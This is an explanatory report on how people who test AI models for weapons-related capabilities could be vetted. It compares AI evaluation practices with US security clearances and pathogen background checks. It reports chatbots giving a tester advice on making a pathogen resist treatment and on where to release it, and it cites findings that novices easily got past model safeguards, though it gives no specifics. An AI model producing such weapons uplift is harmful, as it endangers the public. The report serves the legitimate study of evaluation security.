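# Security clearances and vetting for people who test AI models for weapons-related capabilities

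## What evaluators handle and what vetting checks

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Some evaluations measure how much a model could help a person build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or carry out a cyberattack. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and also bring in third-party evaluators (outside people or organizations). Government institutes run them too. Evaluators may be the first people to see what information about weapons a new model can produce, and may see it with the model's refusals and filters switched off.

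Governments vet people before letting them read military secrets, and the United States also vets people before letting them work with the most dangerous pathogens. Whether AI evaluators should be vetted similarly, and how strictly, is an open question. The options range from checking an identity document to requiring a full security clearance, which is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level.

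The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. Relman was in his home office one evening in the summer of 2025 when the chatbot explained how to alter a well-known pathogen so that it would resist treatment. It also identified a security lapse in a large public transit system where an attacker could release the pathogen. Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

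### Three ways of testing a model

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project that surveys the field, sorts misuse evaluations into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

An automated assessment works like an exam. The evaluator writes questions, each with a reference answer or scoring guide, and runs the model through the set. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how language models do much of the marking there with guides that domain experts wrote, and how staff calibrate the marks against human experts' scores. In cyber evaluations, the model often has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.

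The questions vary considerably in how dangerous they are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a model's scores on several biology question sets, describes the Virology Capabilities Test as covering laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excluding explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test comes closer to hazardous material, with questions on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their possible use in weapons. In chemistry, the company Scale AI and the US Commerce Department's AI testing center (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) produced a set of 600 questions called DualChem. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a Scale researcher gave a sample question that was roughly how to synthesize a protein, which is ordinary science that someone could also misuse.

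Scale keeps the DualChem questions private because, it says, a model that has already seen them would score too well. So a question set can need secrecy even when every question in it is harmless. The reference answers are usually more sensitive. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a set of 70 open-answer biology questions that require expertise only a few specialists have. Anyone with the scoring guide for such a set has some of that expertise in written, verified form.

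In expert probing, or red-teaming, a specialist talks with the model for hours or days to see how far it will go. UK AISI's experts either work through defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal and explore. There is no answer sheet, but the session produces a transcript, and nobody can know in advance what it will contain. Relman told the Times that the chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask.

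Expert evaluators may be among the people best able to misuse the dangerous transcripts their tests produce. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed transcripts for the Times, thought the logistical advice in some of them could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could build a virus from a chatbot's instructions and worried about experienced people instead.

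An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. The largest one here is Amazon's. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The team invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in the four CBRN domains. Each participant received an attacker's biography, a target and a budget. One group used only ordinary internet search, another used a pre-release model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The team found material uplift only in the radiological domain, then added mitigations and retested before broader deployment.

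Vetting here means checking whether a person is trustworthy, before or during access. Gupta and colleagues write that staff "manually vetted" registrants, but the staff were checking eligibility by confirming that people had some coursework, but not much. The eligibility rules in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, also concern skill and safety. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and had to complete biosafety training.

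Trials of this kind expose the most people to the material, though not all of them learn much from it. A beginner who writes a bad plan may not realize it is bad, but the graders know, and a plan with an expert's marks is presumably much more useful than the plan alone. Designers can also pick safer tasks, and UK AISI wants ones that are not harmful but still reveal something about misuse.

### What stays in an evaluator's hands

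Evaluators handle questions, answers and transcripts, and they also learn where a model's safeguards fail. Scale found that models which recognized a chemistry question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 89.6% of novices given models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Percentages like these are safe enough to publish, but the wording that got a particular answer out of a particular model is not, and an evaluator may have it on file months before the developer fixes the weakness.

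The findings can also be sensitive. Zhang and colleagues found that, overall, AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Most of their models were public, but a similar finding about an unreleased model would be useful to a regulator, a competitor and, in a small way, someone choosing which model to misuse.

UK AISI argues that evaluators also need access to a "helpful only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and the ability to turn other safeguards on and off and train the model further. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies give US government testers at CAISI versions with reduced guardrails. Unlike any document on the list, a model with its safeguards off lets its holder keep asking new questions. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*,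 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, but they consider this an extreme case and think companies can likely manage the risks of wider access.

A made-up evaluation shows how the material spreads across a team. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model helps beginners work out why a batch of baker's yeast has stopped growing. Yeast stands in here for something more worrying. Two biologists write the questions and list the faults a good answer must name. Trial staff recruit forty beginners and give half the model with its safeguards off. A server logs every exchange. Separate graders score the answers, and the developer receives a report.

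| Material | Question writers | Trial staff | Beginners | Graders | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | All | All | Their own | All | None, if it keeps no logs |
| Reference answers | All | None | None | All | None |
| Transcripts | None | All, in the logs | Their own, if they had the model | None | None, if it keeps no logs |
| Safeguard weaknesses | None | Any that show in the logs | Any they stumble on | None | Those in the report |
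| Findings | After the trial | After the trial | None | None | Yes |
| Access to the model | None | Yes | Half of them | None | Yes |

Two features of the example come from Zhang and colleagues, whose data collectors could not see most of the reference answers and whose platform recorded every call to a model. They did this to protect the science and catch cheating, but it also limits what any one person could leak. The developer's column reflects UK AISI's request for guarantees that companies will not log its tests, which it wants to keep secret from the companies it is testing. In a small team, one biologist may write the questions, probe the model and grade the replies, and the table then has a single column with "all" in nearly every row.

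### Hazardous, classified and proprietary information

Hazardous information is true information that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread. It doesn't need an official label, and people disagree about what counts. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, showed the Times conversations that he found alarming and withheld others as too dangerous to share. Google replied that its biologists had judged the information in the Gemini chats to be publicly available and not harmful. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic objected that plausible-sounding text falls far short of what someone would need to act. Information that is only partly accurate may still be hazardous. One scientist got 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and thought they could significantly help an attacker despite containing mistakes.

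Governments decide what information is classified. In the United States, the government must generally own, produce or control the information, and an authorized official must judge that its release could damage national security. A chatbot's answer does not become classified merely by being dangerous. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, since the US legal category of Restricted Data can apply whoever produced the information. Evaluations involve classified material when evaluators use government knowledge to write the test or judge the answer. Amazon has run a trial across all four CBRN domains, so the UK government's earlier claim in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because these require "access to very sensitive knowledge", seems too broad. However, if the reference answer is a state secret, only people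 whom the state has cleared can do the marking.

Proprietary information belongs to a company and includes trade secrets, which US law defines roughly as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unreleased model's design would normally qualify. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can sometimes work out its size and architecture without being told. They also worry that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

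An evaluator who checks an unreleased model's weapons answers against a classified reference handles classified information, company secrets, and hazardous but unclassified information at once. The clearance determines only whether the government will show the evaluator the reference. Access to the company's secrets depends on a contract, and the hazardous but unclassified answers may fall under neither set of rules. Relman said he kept the pathogen's name out of the newspaper as a matter of conscience.

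### The ladder of vetting

Practice varies by country and employer, but the available checks fall into five rungs.

| Rung | Who checks | What they look at | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and affiliation check | The developer or evaluating organization | Identity documents; employer or university | Impostors and anonymous users |
| Employer's background check | The employer, often through a screening firm | Past jobs, qualifications, references, criminal record where the law allows | False credentials; a record of fraud or violence |
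| Government background check without clearance | Police or a security agency | The government's own criminal, immigration and terrorism records | People whom the law bars, or whom the authorities know to be dangerous and an employer could not identify |
| Security clearance | Government investigators and the officials who decide the case | Finances, foreign ties, drug use, past conduct, honesty in the application | Spies, and people whom a foreign state could bribe or blackmail |
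| Clearance with continuing suitability assessment | The government, together with supervisors and often medical staff | All of the above, plus behavior and reliability while the person has access | A trusted person who changes |

The FBI's check on people who work with listed pathogens is at the third level of vetting. Up to that level, checkers compare a name with records, which is quick and catches people who have already done something wrong. The biggest change comes at the fourth level, where clearance investigators try to predict what a person with a clean record might do under pressure. To do this, they need to look into debts, relatives abroad and other matters that applicants may not want to discuss. The fifth level exists because even a correct prediction can become outdated.

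None of the five checks shows whether an evaluator is careful. Someone who passes them all can still leave a laptop on a train or lose a password to a hacker, who can then use the model without its safeguards. Organizations guard against carelessness with other measures, which they can apply to people whether or not they have been vetted.

Need to know is the rule that even a cleared person sees only the information that a task requires. UK AISI splits its staff into groups with named lists and different access, and it uses code names for the companies it works with and for each pre-release test. Confidentiality agreements let a company sue someone who discloses its information, but they don't help it decide whom to trust with that information. They matter most where people could easily talk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that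 uplift-trial participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information about the task.

Technical controls limit what a person can do. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire when the work ends, access through an interface that never exposes the model's parameters, and audit trails showing who opened which file. They also list personnel screening as a safeguard, and a company could reasonably relax one safeguard if it strengthened another. An evaluator who can reach the model only from a monitored room for two weeks is less of a worry than one with an open-ended login at home, whatever their background checks found. But technical controls can't fully replace screening, because evaluators remember what they learn. Closing Relman's account would have stopped him from asking the chatbot more questions, but he would still have remembered the pathogen, the modification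 and the gap in the transit system's security.

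## Security clearances for defense contractors and outside security assessors

Many third-party evaluators work for companies, nonprofits or universities. The United States shares secrets with people at such organizations through the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created to replace agencies' separate programs. *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers most of the program. DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the US government's classified contracts.

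Suppose a defense contractor agrees to test an AI model for the government and needs a virologist to grade the model's answers against a classified reference. It hires a US citizen who has never held a clearance. Before she can read the reference, the government must grant her a personnel clearance and the company a facility clearance.

### The employee's clearance

The rules are in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a regulation that the government updates online. The virologist's employer must decide that she needs classified access for a particular contract before asking the government to process her for a clearance. It may request clearances only for as many people as the work requires, and may not use requests to build "a cache of cleared employees". That would make it harder for an AI evaluation company that wanted cleared specialists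 ready for the next model. The company can start the process before her first day if she has accepted a written job offer and will begin work within 45 days of becoming eligible.

The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, money, drug use and police record. She also gives fingerprints and shows original or certified proof of citizenship. The company's facility security officer reads the form to check that it is complete, but may not use it for anything else or share it within the company, even with her manager. DCSA has begun replacing the form with a simpler one. Just over 300 copies of the new form were completed in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting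 reform.

Investigators then look into her background, more thoroughly for Top Secret than for Secret. They use automated record checks wherever possible and interviews to follow up on possible problems. Some agencies can also require a polygraph.

Other officials, called adjudicators, judge the results against a published directive, Security Executive Agent Directive 4. Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists circumstances that can reduce the concern, so an old debt that the virologist has paid off won't necessarily disqualify her. If adjudicators still have doubts after weighing all the evidence, they must refuse the clearance. Foreign influence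 is probably the most difficult guideline for a scientist, since someone who has spent twenty years in international research will have close colleagues abroad, and perhaps a spouse or in-laws.

Refusals are rare. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), from the office that oversees the program's policy, record a briefing by Perry Russell-Hunter, director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. He said that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. When adjudicators want to refuse or revoke a contractor's clearance, they set out their case in a statement of reasons. Over the previous year, his office had reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

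The 98 percent figure doesn't mean that 98 percent of the experts an AI company might want would pass. It mixes newcomers with people who already held clearances, and it leaves out people whose employers expected trouble and never put them forward, as well as people who wouldn't apply. The Performance Accountability Council writes that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting.

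Once adjudicators find the virologist eligible, she signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. If she refuses to sign, her employer must deny her access and report the refusal. Need to know still applies, so she can read the reference answers on viruses that she needs for grading but not the nuclear answers, even if they are classified at the same level.

### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that reports on the clearance system, published DCSA's latest figures for contractors after an advisory committee meeting due in September 2026. The figures are average times in days for people seeking a first clearance.

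| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

If the virologist's employer started her case on January 1, she would on average get a Secret clearance in mid-July or a Top Secret clearance at the start of September. For more than half of that time, her finished investigation would be waiting for adjudicators or under review. At the March 2026 committee meeting, a DCSA adviser explained that the agency had worked through a backlog of investigations and so sent a large number of cases to the adjudicators. According to ISOO, the adjudicators then had a backlog of about 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases.

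Older figures for Secret clearances look better partly because DCSA used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that basis, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 156 days for a contractor's Secret clearance in March. DCSA now counts every case, so the rise from 156 to 197 days doesn't show how much, if at all, the service has slowed. The Performance Accountability Council reports both measures for the investigation alone. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, investigations for high-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret access, took 67 days for the fastest 90 percent and 82 days for all cases.

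Contractors wait longer than those government-wide numbers suggest. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that the government-wide averages include very many military recruits, whose cases give quite different results. The government's targets for the whole process are 75 days for high-risk positions and 40 for moderate-risk ones, a category that includes Secret clearances. The contractor averages are more than three times the high-risk target and nearly five times the moderate-risk one. GAO has found the government's timeliness data too unreliable for proper oversight, so both sets of numbers are open to question. It also found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance consistently lengthened from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

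The government can grant temporary eligibility while the full investigation continues if nothing adverse has turned up, normally for no more than a year. But temporary Secret eligibility doesn't cover Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information. An evaluator who needed such data to test an AI model would have to wait for a final decision, unless she already had a final Secret clearance and was moving up to Top Secret. The government can also withdraw temporary eligibility without giving her a right of appeal.

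These delays matter more for AI testing than for building a submarine. If a tester requests a clearance only when the model is ready, the clearance will probably arrive too late for pre-release testing. In practice, the work would go to people who already have clearances.

### After the decision

The government used to reinvestigate people every few years. It now enrolls them in continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking official records and alert security staff to anything new, such as an arrest. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 of the people enrolled are in industry. This figure roughly indicates the number of cleared contractor employees but probably overstates it, because some people stay enrolled after changing employers or leaving trusted positions.

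A person still has to investigate each alert. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the number of alerts awaiting follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Industry representatives complained at the latest committee meeting that DCSA has no firm deadline for resolving them. Someone with an open alert often keeps working in their current job but can't move to a new contract. Continuous vetting may therefore be slow to remove a person who has become a risk, while holding up someone whose alert turns out to be harmless.

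The employer must also report adverse information about a cleared employee, meaning anything that suggests poor character or a weakened ability to protect secrets. This duty lasts as long as the employee remains eligible for access, even if she no longer needs it.

The standard nondisclosure agreement binds the virologist even after her contract and her access end. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she has to ask before disclosing it. People with access to the most closely held intelligence sign a further agreement to submit any writing that touches on it to the government before publication. This prepublication review covers novels as well as scientific papers. Contractors also need official approval to publish information about a classified contract, even when the information is unclassified.

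That last rule could affect AI research considerably. An evaluator might want to publish a table showing that one model beat another on harmless questions. If the questions were part of a classified contract, she would have to submit the table for review first. The review may be reasonable, since a list of what a model got wrong can hint at what the government knows. But a researcher whose career depends on publishing might prefer to turn the contract down.

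### The company's clearance

The virologist still can't see anything classified until her employer has a facility clearance. A company can't apply for one on its own. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company's access must serve a legitimate government need. The company must also be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its facility security officer and the official in charge of detecting insider threats all need clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. Other executives can sometimes stay uncleared if the company formally excludes them from access to classified information.

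A company needs separate approval of its safes, rooms and procedures to store classified material, but not to have its employees read it elsewhere. An evaluation company could therefore hold a facility clearance, keep nothing classified on site and send a virologist to a government building to grade a model's answers. In the March 2026 minutes, industry representatives said that getting a secure room accredited took 12 to 18 months and blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organization.

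Small organizations may soon have another option, because Congress has set up a pilot program in which contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared, approved systems instead of building their own. But universities have trouble even at the earlier step. Industry representatives told DCSA that it was judging universities as if they were structured like commercial companies, and asked it to adapt the process. According to ISOO's record of the slides, DCSA is "aware" of the problem.

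A professor can do classified work without waiting for her university to be cleared. If a cleared contractor hires her as a consultant, the manual treats her as that contractor's employee for security purposes. She still needs her own clearance, and she can read classified material only on the contractor's premises or during authorized visits. A government agency can also grant an individual access directly, outside the industrial program. These routes are probably more realistic for an academic who spends a few days a year testing models.

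A facility clearance doesn't guarantee frequent security reviews. GAO reports that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and carried out just over 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025. If each review covered one facility, a typical facility would go more than two and a half years between reviews, although the Defense Department's baseline is generally 12 or 18 months. DCSA recorded 815 security violations that year, meaning failures to follow the rules that could reasonably have led to the loss or exposure of classified information. They included "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified computer. Even a loyal AI evaluator could cause a spill by pasting a classified answer into an ordinary chatbot.

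### Foreign ownership, control or influence

The government also checks whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A US company is under FOCI if a foreign interest can direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or damage classified work, whether or not it has used that power. The company fills in Standard Form 328, and officials weigh the answers alongside the foreign owner's country, any history of espionage against the United States, the sensitivity of the information and the company's record of obeying the law.

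The safeguards required depend on how much control the foreign interest has over the company. If it holds a small stake with no right to a board seat, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough. If it doesn't control the company but is entitled to a seat, the government can ask for a security control agreement, under which at least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director. If it effectively owns the company, a special security agreement can let it keep a say in the business while denying it a board majority and unauthorized access to classified information.

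If the virologist worked for the US subsidiary of a British evaluation company, the subsidiary could get a facility clearance under a special security agreement. Its parent couldn't get one because it isn't organized under US law. For access to Top Secret information or Restricted Data, the government would normally also have to find that the access served the national interest. Congress has exempted some companies from allied countries from that requirement since October 2020.

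Foreign income or loans can complicate a company's clearance even if it has no foreign shareholders. The government may ask the company to diversify its income, change a loan or separate its classified work from the rest of the business. An AI evaluation nonprofit with a large overseas donor and contracts with developers in several countries would have several such ties to explain. Even ordinary defense companies find the paperwork burdensome. Jane Dinkel, an industry member of the advisory committee, said that a question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial arrangements. She asked DCSA to narrow it.

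### Experts who are not US citizens

Non-citizens can't get a US security clearance, even if they have lived in the country for decades. A Limited Access Authorization gives a non-citizen access to particular classified information without making them eligible for a clearance.

The manual reserves this authorization for "rare circumstances". The person must have unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, and there must be no cleared or clearable US citizen readily available. A senior official at the agency that owns the contract has to approve the request. The authorization goes no higher than Secret. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it covers one program or project and ends when the work does. A foreign expert who helped test one model under such an authorization might need a new one to test another.

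The ceiling is only part of the restriction. The authorization also excludes:

- Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, a related category of nuclear information;
- intelligence information;
- communications security information, such as material about government encryption;
- anything that US officials have not cleared for release to the expert's own country, or have barred from foreign disclosure;
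- information that another government supplied, whether in confidence or already classified;
- NATO information, unless the expert comes from a NATO country, has a NATO clearance certificate from its government and is working on a specific NATO contract.

For example, a Dutch virologist who knows more about one family of viruses than any American might qualify to help with a Secret military study of how to treat soldiers, if US officials agreed to release the information to the Netherlands. She couldn't see reference answers that drew on intelligence about another country's weapons program, however urgently the evaluators needed her. A Dutch nuclear physicist would be worse off, because the answers that most needed his expertise would probably be Restricted Data. Neither could get temporary eligibility while waiting for a decision.

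The Limited Access Authorization is a poor model for AI testing if the aim is to bring in foreign experts regularly, because its designers assumed that foreigners would be a last resort on a defense contract. But its exclusions apply to classified information, so they would not affect a Dutch virologist who wrote unclassified questions or looked for weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

### People who assess other organizations' security

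Outside security assessors resemble AI evaluators more closely than a missile company's employees do. They work at an organization briefly and leave knowing where its defenses are weak. Much of what they learn is unclassified but would be damaging if disclosed.

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether the department's suppliers protect sensitive but unclassified information. Suppliers assess themselves at the lowest level, but many at Level 2 will need an assessment by an independent company. The government did not yet require Level 2 at the time of ISOO's March 2026 meeting, so there was little evidence on whether the program could find enough vetted assessors.

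In October 2024, the department published the program's rule, 32 CFR Part 170, which requires assessors to undergo a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind used for a Secret clearance. They fill in the same Standard Form 86, but a favorable result doesn't give them a clearance. Assessors who aren't eligible for that investigation must meet a standard that the department accepts as equivalent, which may allow foreign nationals to become assessors. The assessment companies go through a FOCI review that uses the same factors as a facility clearance.

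In this program, the department decides whether a person is trustworthy without also deciding whether to give them access to classified information. An AI evaluator who sees hazardous but unclassified answers could go through the same kind of check, without a classified contract or a lifelong duty to protect classified information. The check might not be quick, since the investigation alone takes an average of 59 days when a contractor's employee needs it for a Secret clearance. It would also need a government sponsor. The Defense Department arranges investigations of CMMC assessors because it wants its own suppliers assessed, but an AI developer that hires a tester privately has no right to order one.

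Besides requiring an investigation, the 2024 rule barred assessors from doing the work on personal devices and from sharing what they learned about a supplier with people outside that assessment. These restrictions guard against carelessness and would be easy to apply to an evaluator who has access to a model with its safeguards off.

Britain has taken a stricter approach to penetration testers, who break into computer systems with permission to find their flaws. Under the CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test the systems of government bodies and other important public services. It has required the testers to hold a clearance known as Security Check. A tester who gets into a government network may come across sensitive files outside the assignment, and nobody can be sure beforehand which ones. The US manual deals with a similar problem by applying its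 rules to contracts whose workers don't need classified information but can't reasonably be prevented from seeing or hearing it. An evaluator working alone with an AI model is in that position only if the model or the computer it runs on holds classified information. An ordinary commercial model may give an unexpected answer that is just as dangerous, but that answer will usually be unclassified.

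## Background checks for workers with dangerous pathogens

Anthrax bacteria are dangerous but not classified, so a scientist doesn't need a security clearance to grow them. In the United States she needs approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. The program vets people for the risk that they might misuse what they handle, rather than for their ability to keep government secrets. A similar concern applies to evaluators who see hazardous but unclassified answers from an AI model, although those answers are harder to secure than bacteria.

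### The agents on the list

Select agents are the bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. At the end of 2024 the list included anthrax, Ebola, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and ricin, along with African swine fever and other diseases that mainly threaten farms. Fourteen entries were in Tier 1, the category for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic damage. Tier 1 includes plague and smallpox, as well as foot-and-mouth disease, because an outbreak could ruin livestock farmers. Officials review the list at least every two years, and their latest changes took effect in January 2025.

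*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) traces the controls to a case from 1995. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a private culture collection. He used a fake letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The collection shipped the vials, and its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain that they were late. No law prohibited Harris from possessing plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

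Morse worked at CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first select agent rules, which took effect in 1997. The rules covered only laboratories that shipped or received the agents. When the FBI asked CDC in 2001 for a list of every laboratory holding anthrax, the list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had kept their own stocks for years had never needed to register. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 then made it illegal for certain categories of people to possess select agents, and a 2002 bioterrorism law required every laboratory holding them to register and everyone with access to undergo an FBI check.

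### The FBI's security risk assessment

This check is called a security risk assessment. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), a set of slides for laboratories, describes the steps.

Suppose the Dutch virologist, who could at best get a narrow authorization for classified work, takes a job at an American university that studies Ebola. The university has to register for Ebola work and tell the government that she has a legitimate need for access. She must already be in the United States on a valid visa. She sends the FBI a completed FD-961 form and her fingerprints.

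FBI analysts compare the applicant's fingerprints with American criminal records, Defense Department files, Canadian police data, and immigration and terrorism records. They also search for the applicant's name in court records, police reports, lists of wanted people, the no-fly list and the FBI's own classified databases. The mental health records on the FBI's list of sources come from the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, so they would contain little about a civilian who had seen a private psychiatrist. The analysts don't interview the applicant or the applicant's colleagues. They send their result to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or denies access to the pathogens.

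A worker's approval lasts three years, during which the FBI receives an automatic notice if police arrest the worker. The FBI also enrolls workers born abroad in a Homeland Security service that sends an alert when their details appear in a later immigration or border record.

A cleaner or an electrician may not need a background check. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines access as being able to carry, use or manipulate an agent, or to gain possession of one. Someone whose duties don't involve such access can enter the laboratory without a check if an approved person escorts them. An AI evaluation team could use a similar rule for graders and trial staff who never use the unrestricted model.

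Congress decided in advance which facts disqualify a person:

| Ground | Whom the law covers |
|---|---|
| Crime | Anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison; fugitives |
| Drugs | Unlawful users of a controlled substance |
| Mental health | Anyone "adjudicated as a mental defective", in the statute's old wording, or committed to a mental institution |
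| Military record | Anyone with a dishonorable discharge |
| Immigration status | Foreigners who are in the United States unlawfully |
| Nationality | Citizens of a country that the State Department has designated a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents |
| Affiliation | Anyone acting for such a country's government, and members or agents of a terrorist organization |
| Suspicion | Anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organization, or of being a foreign power's agent |

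The last ground, suspicion, comes from a separate passage of the U.S. Code. Officials must deny access to anyone in the first seven rows, but they may either limit or deny access for someone who is only under suspicion.

The check is both more lenient and more rigid than a clearance. The table doesn't include debts, heavy drinking or relatives in Moscow, which clearance adjudicators would examine closely. But unlike adjudicators, the FBI can't forgive an old mistake. A sixty-year-old professor with a conviction from her student days stays barred if the crime carried a possible sentence of more than a year, even if the judge only fined her. The FBI also counts marijuana use within the past year against applicants, even in states that have legalized it.

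The difference from a clearance is much larger for foreign scientists. A Dutch virologist can work with live Ebola on the same terms as her American colleagues. A Chinese virologist with a valid visa can too, because China isn't on the State Department's list of terrorism sponsors. An Iranian on a student visa can't, even with a clean record, but the nationality bar no longer applies if she becomes a permanent resident. Congress evidently treated nationality as a rough warning sign for a few countries and relied on individual checks for everyone else.

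Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a US government policy, dated July 20, 2026, that prohibits some federally funded life sciences work involving designated countries, institutions or individuals of concern. It also requires a risk review of other foreign research. The policy governs funding and doesn't change the FBI check, so a foreign virologist could now pass the check and still lose funding for her project.

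### How many people the check stops

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents at 230 organizations, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Universities accounted for the largest share, at 38 percent. The program granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals that year, and the FBI identified 18 people as barred. These are the latest annual figures, published in September 2025.

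Of the 18 people who failed, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had disqualifying convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one was barred on the mental health ground. None was barred over links to terrorism or a foreign government. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. Between 10 and 30 people failed each year from 2015 to 2023, so 18 was a typical number. By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments since the program began and found 500 restricted persons, or about one in 177 assessments.

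It's hard to say how much those 500 refusals improved safety. Most of the people barred in 2024 had a problem with their papers, an old crime or drugs, and nobody knows whether any of them would have misused a pathogen. The check could also deter people who know they would fail it, but the statistics don't count them. At the least, someone trying to order a pathogen the way Larry Wayne Harris did would now need a registered laboratory as well as a letterhead.

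Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, and Morse cites an earlier study that found none among 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010. These findings are encouraging, but a theft could go unnoticed because a scientist could take a tiny sample from a flask and grow more elsewhere, and an inventory of flasks wouldn't show it. Accidents are far easier to detect. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, such as needlesticks, spills and animal bites. They offered medical care or monitoring to 945 people, and nobody fell ill. Most of the release reports came from unregistered laboratories, which often don't know they have a select agent until they have identified it in a patient's sample.

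Congress would probably have to extend federal law before an AI company could put its biology evaluators through the same check. The law ties the check to the possession of listed agents, and a company that holds only questions and transcripts has nothing to register. The check would be an attractive option because it is open to foreigners and doesn't involve months of interviews and adjudication. Some evaluators will have already passed it for their laboratory jobs, and a company could ask them about it, but that would favor people who work with live pathogens over equally knowledgeable people who work on computers.

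### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

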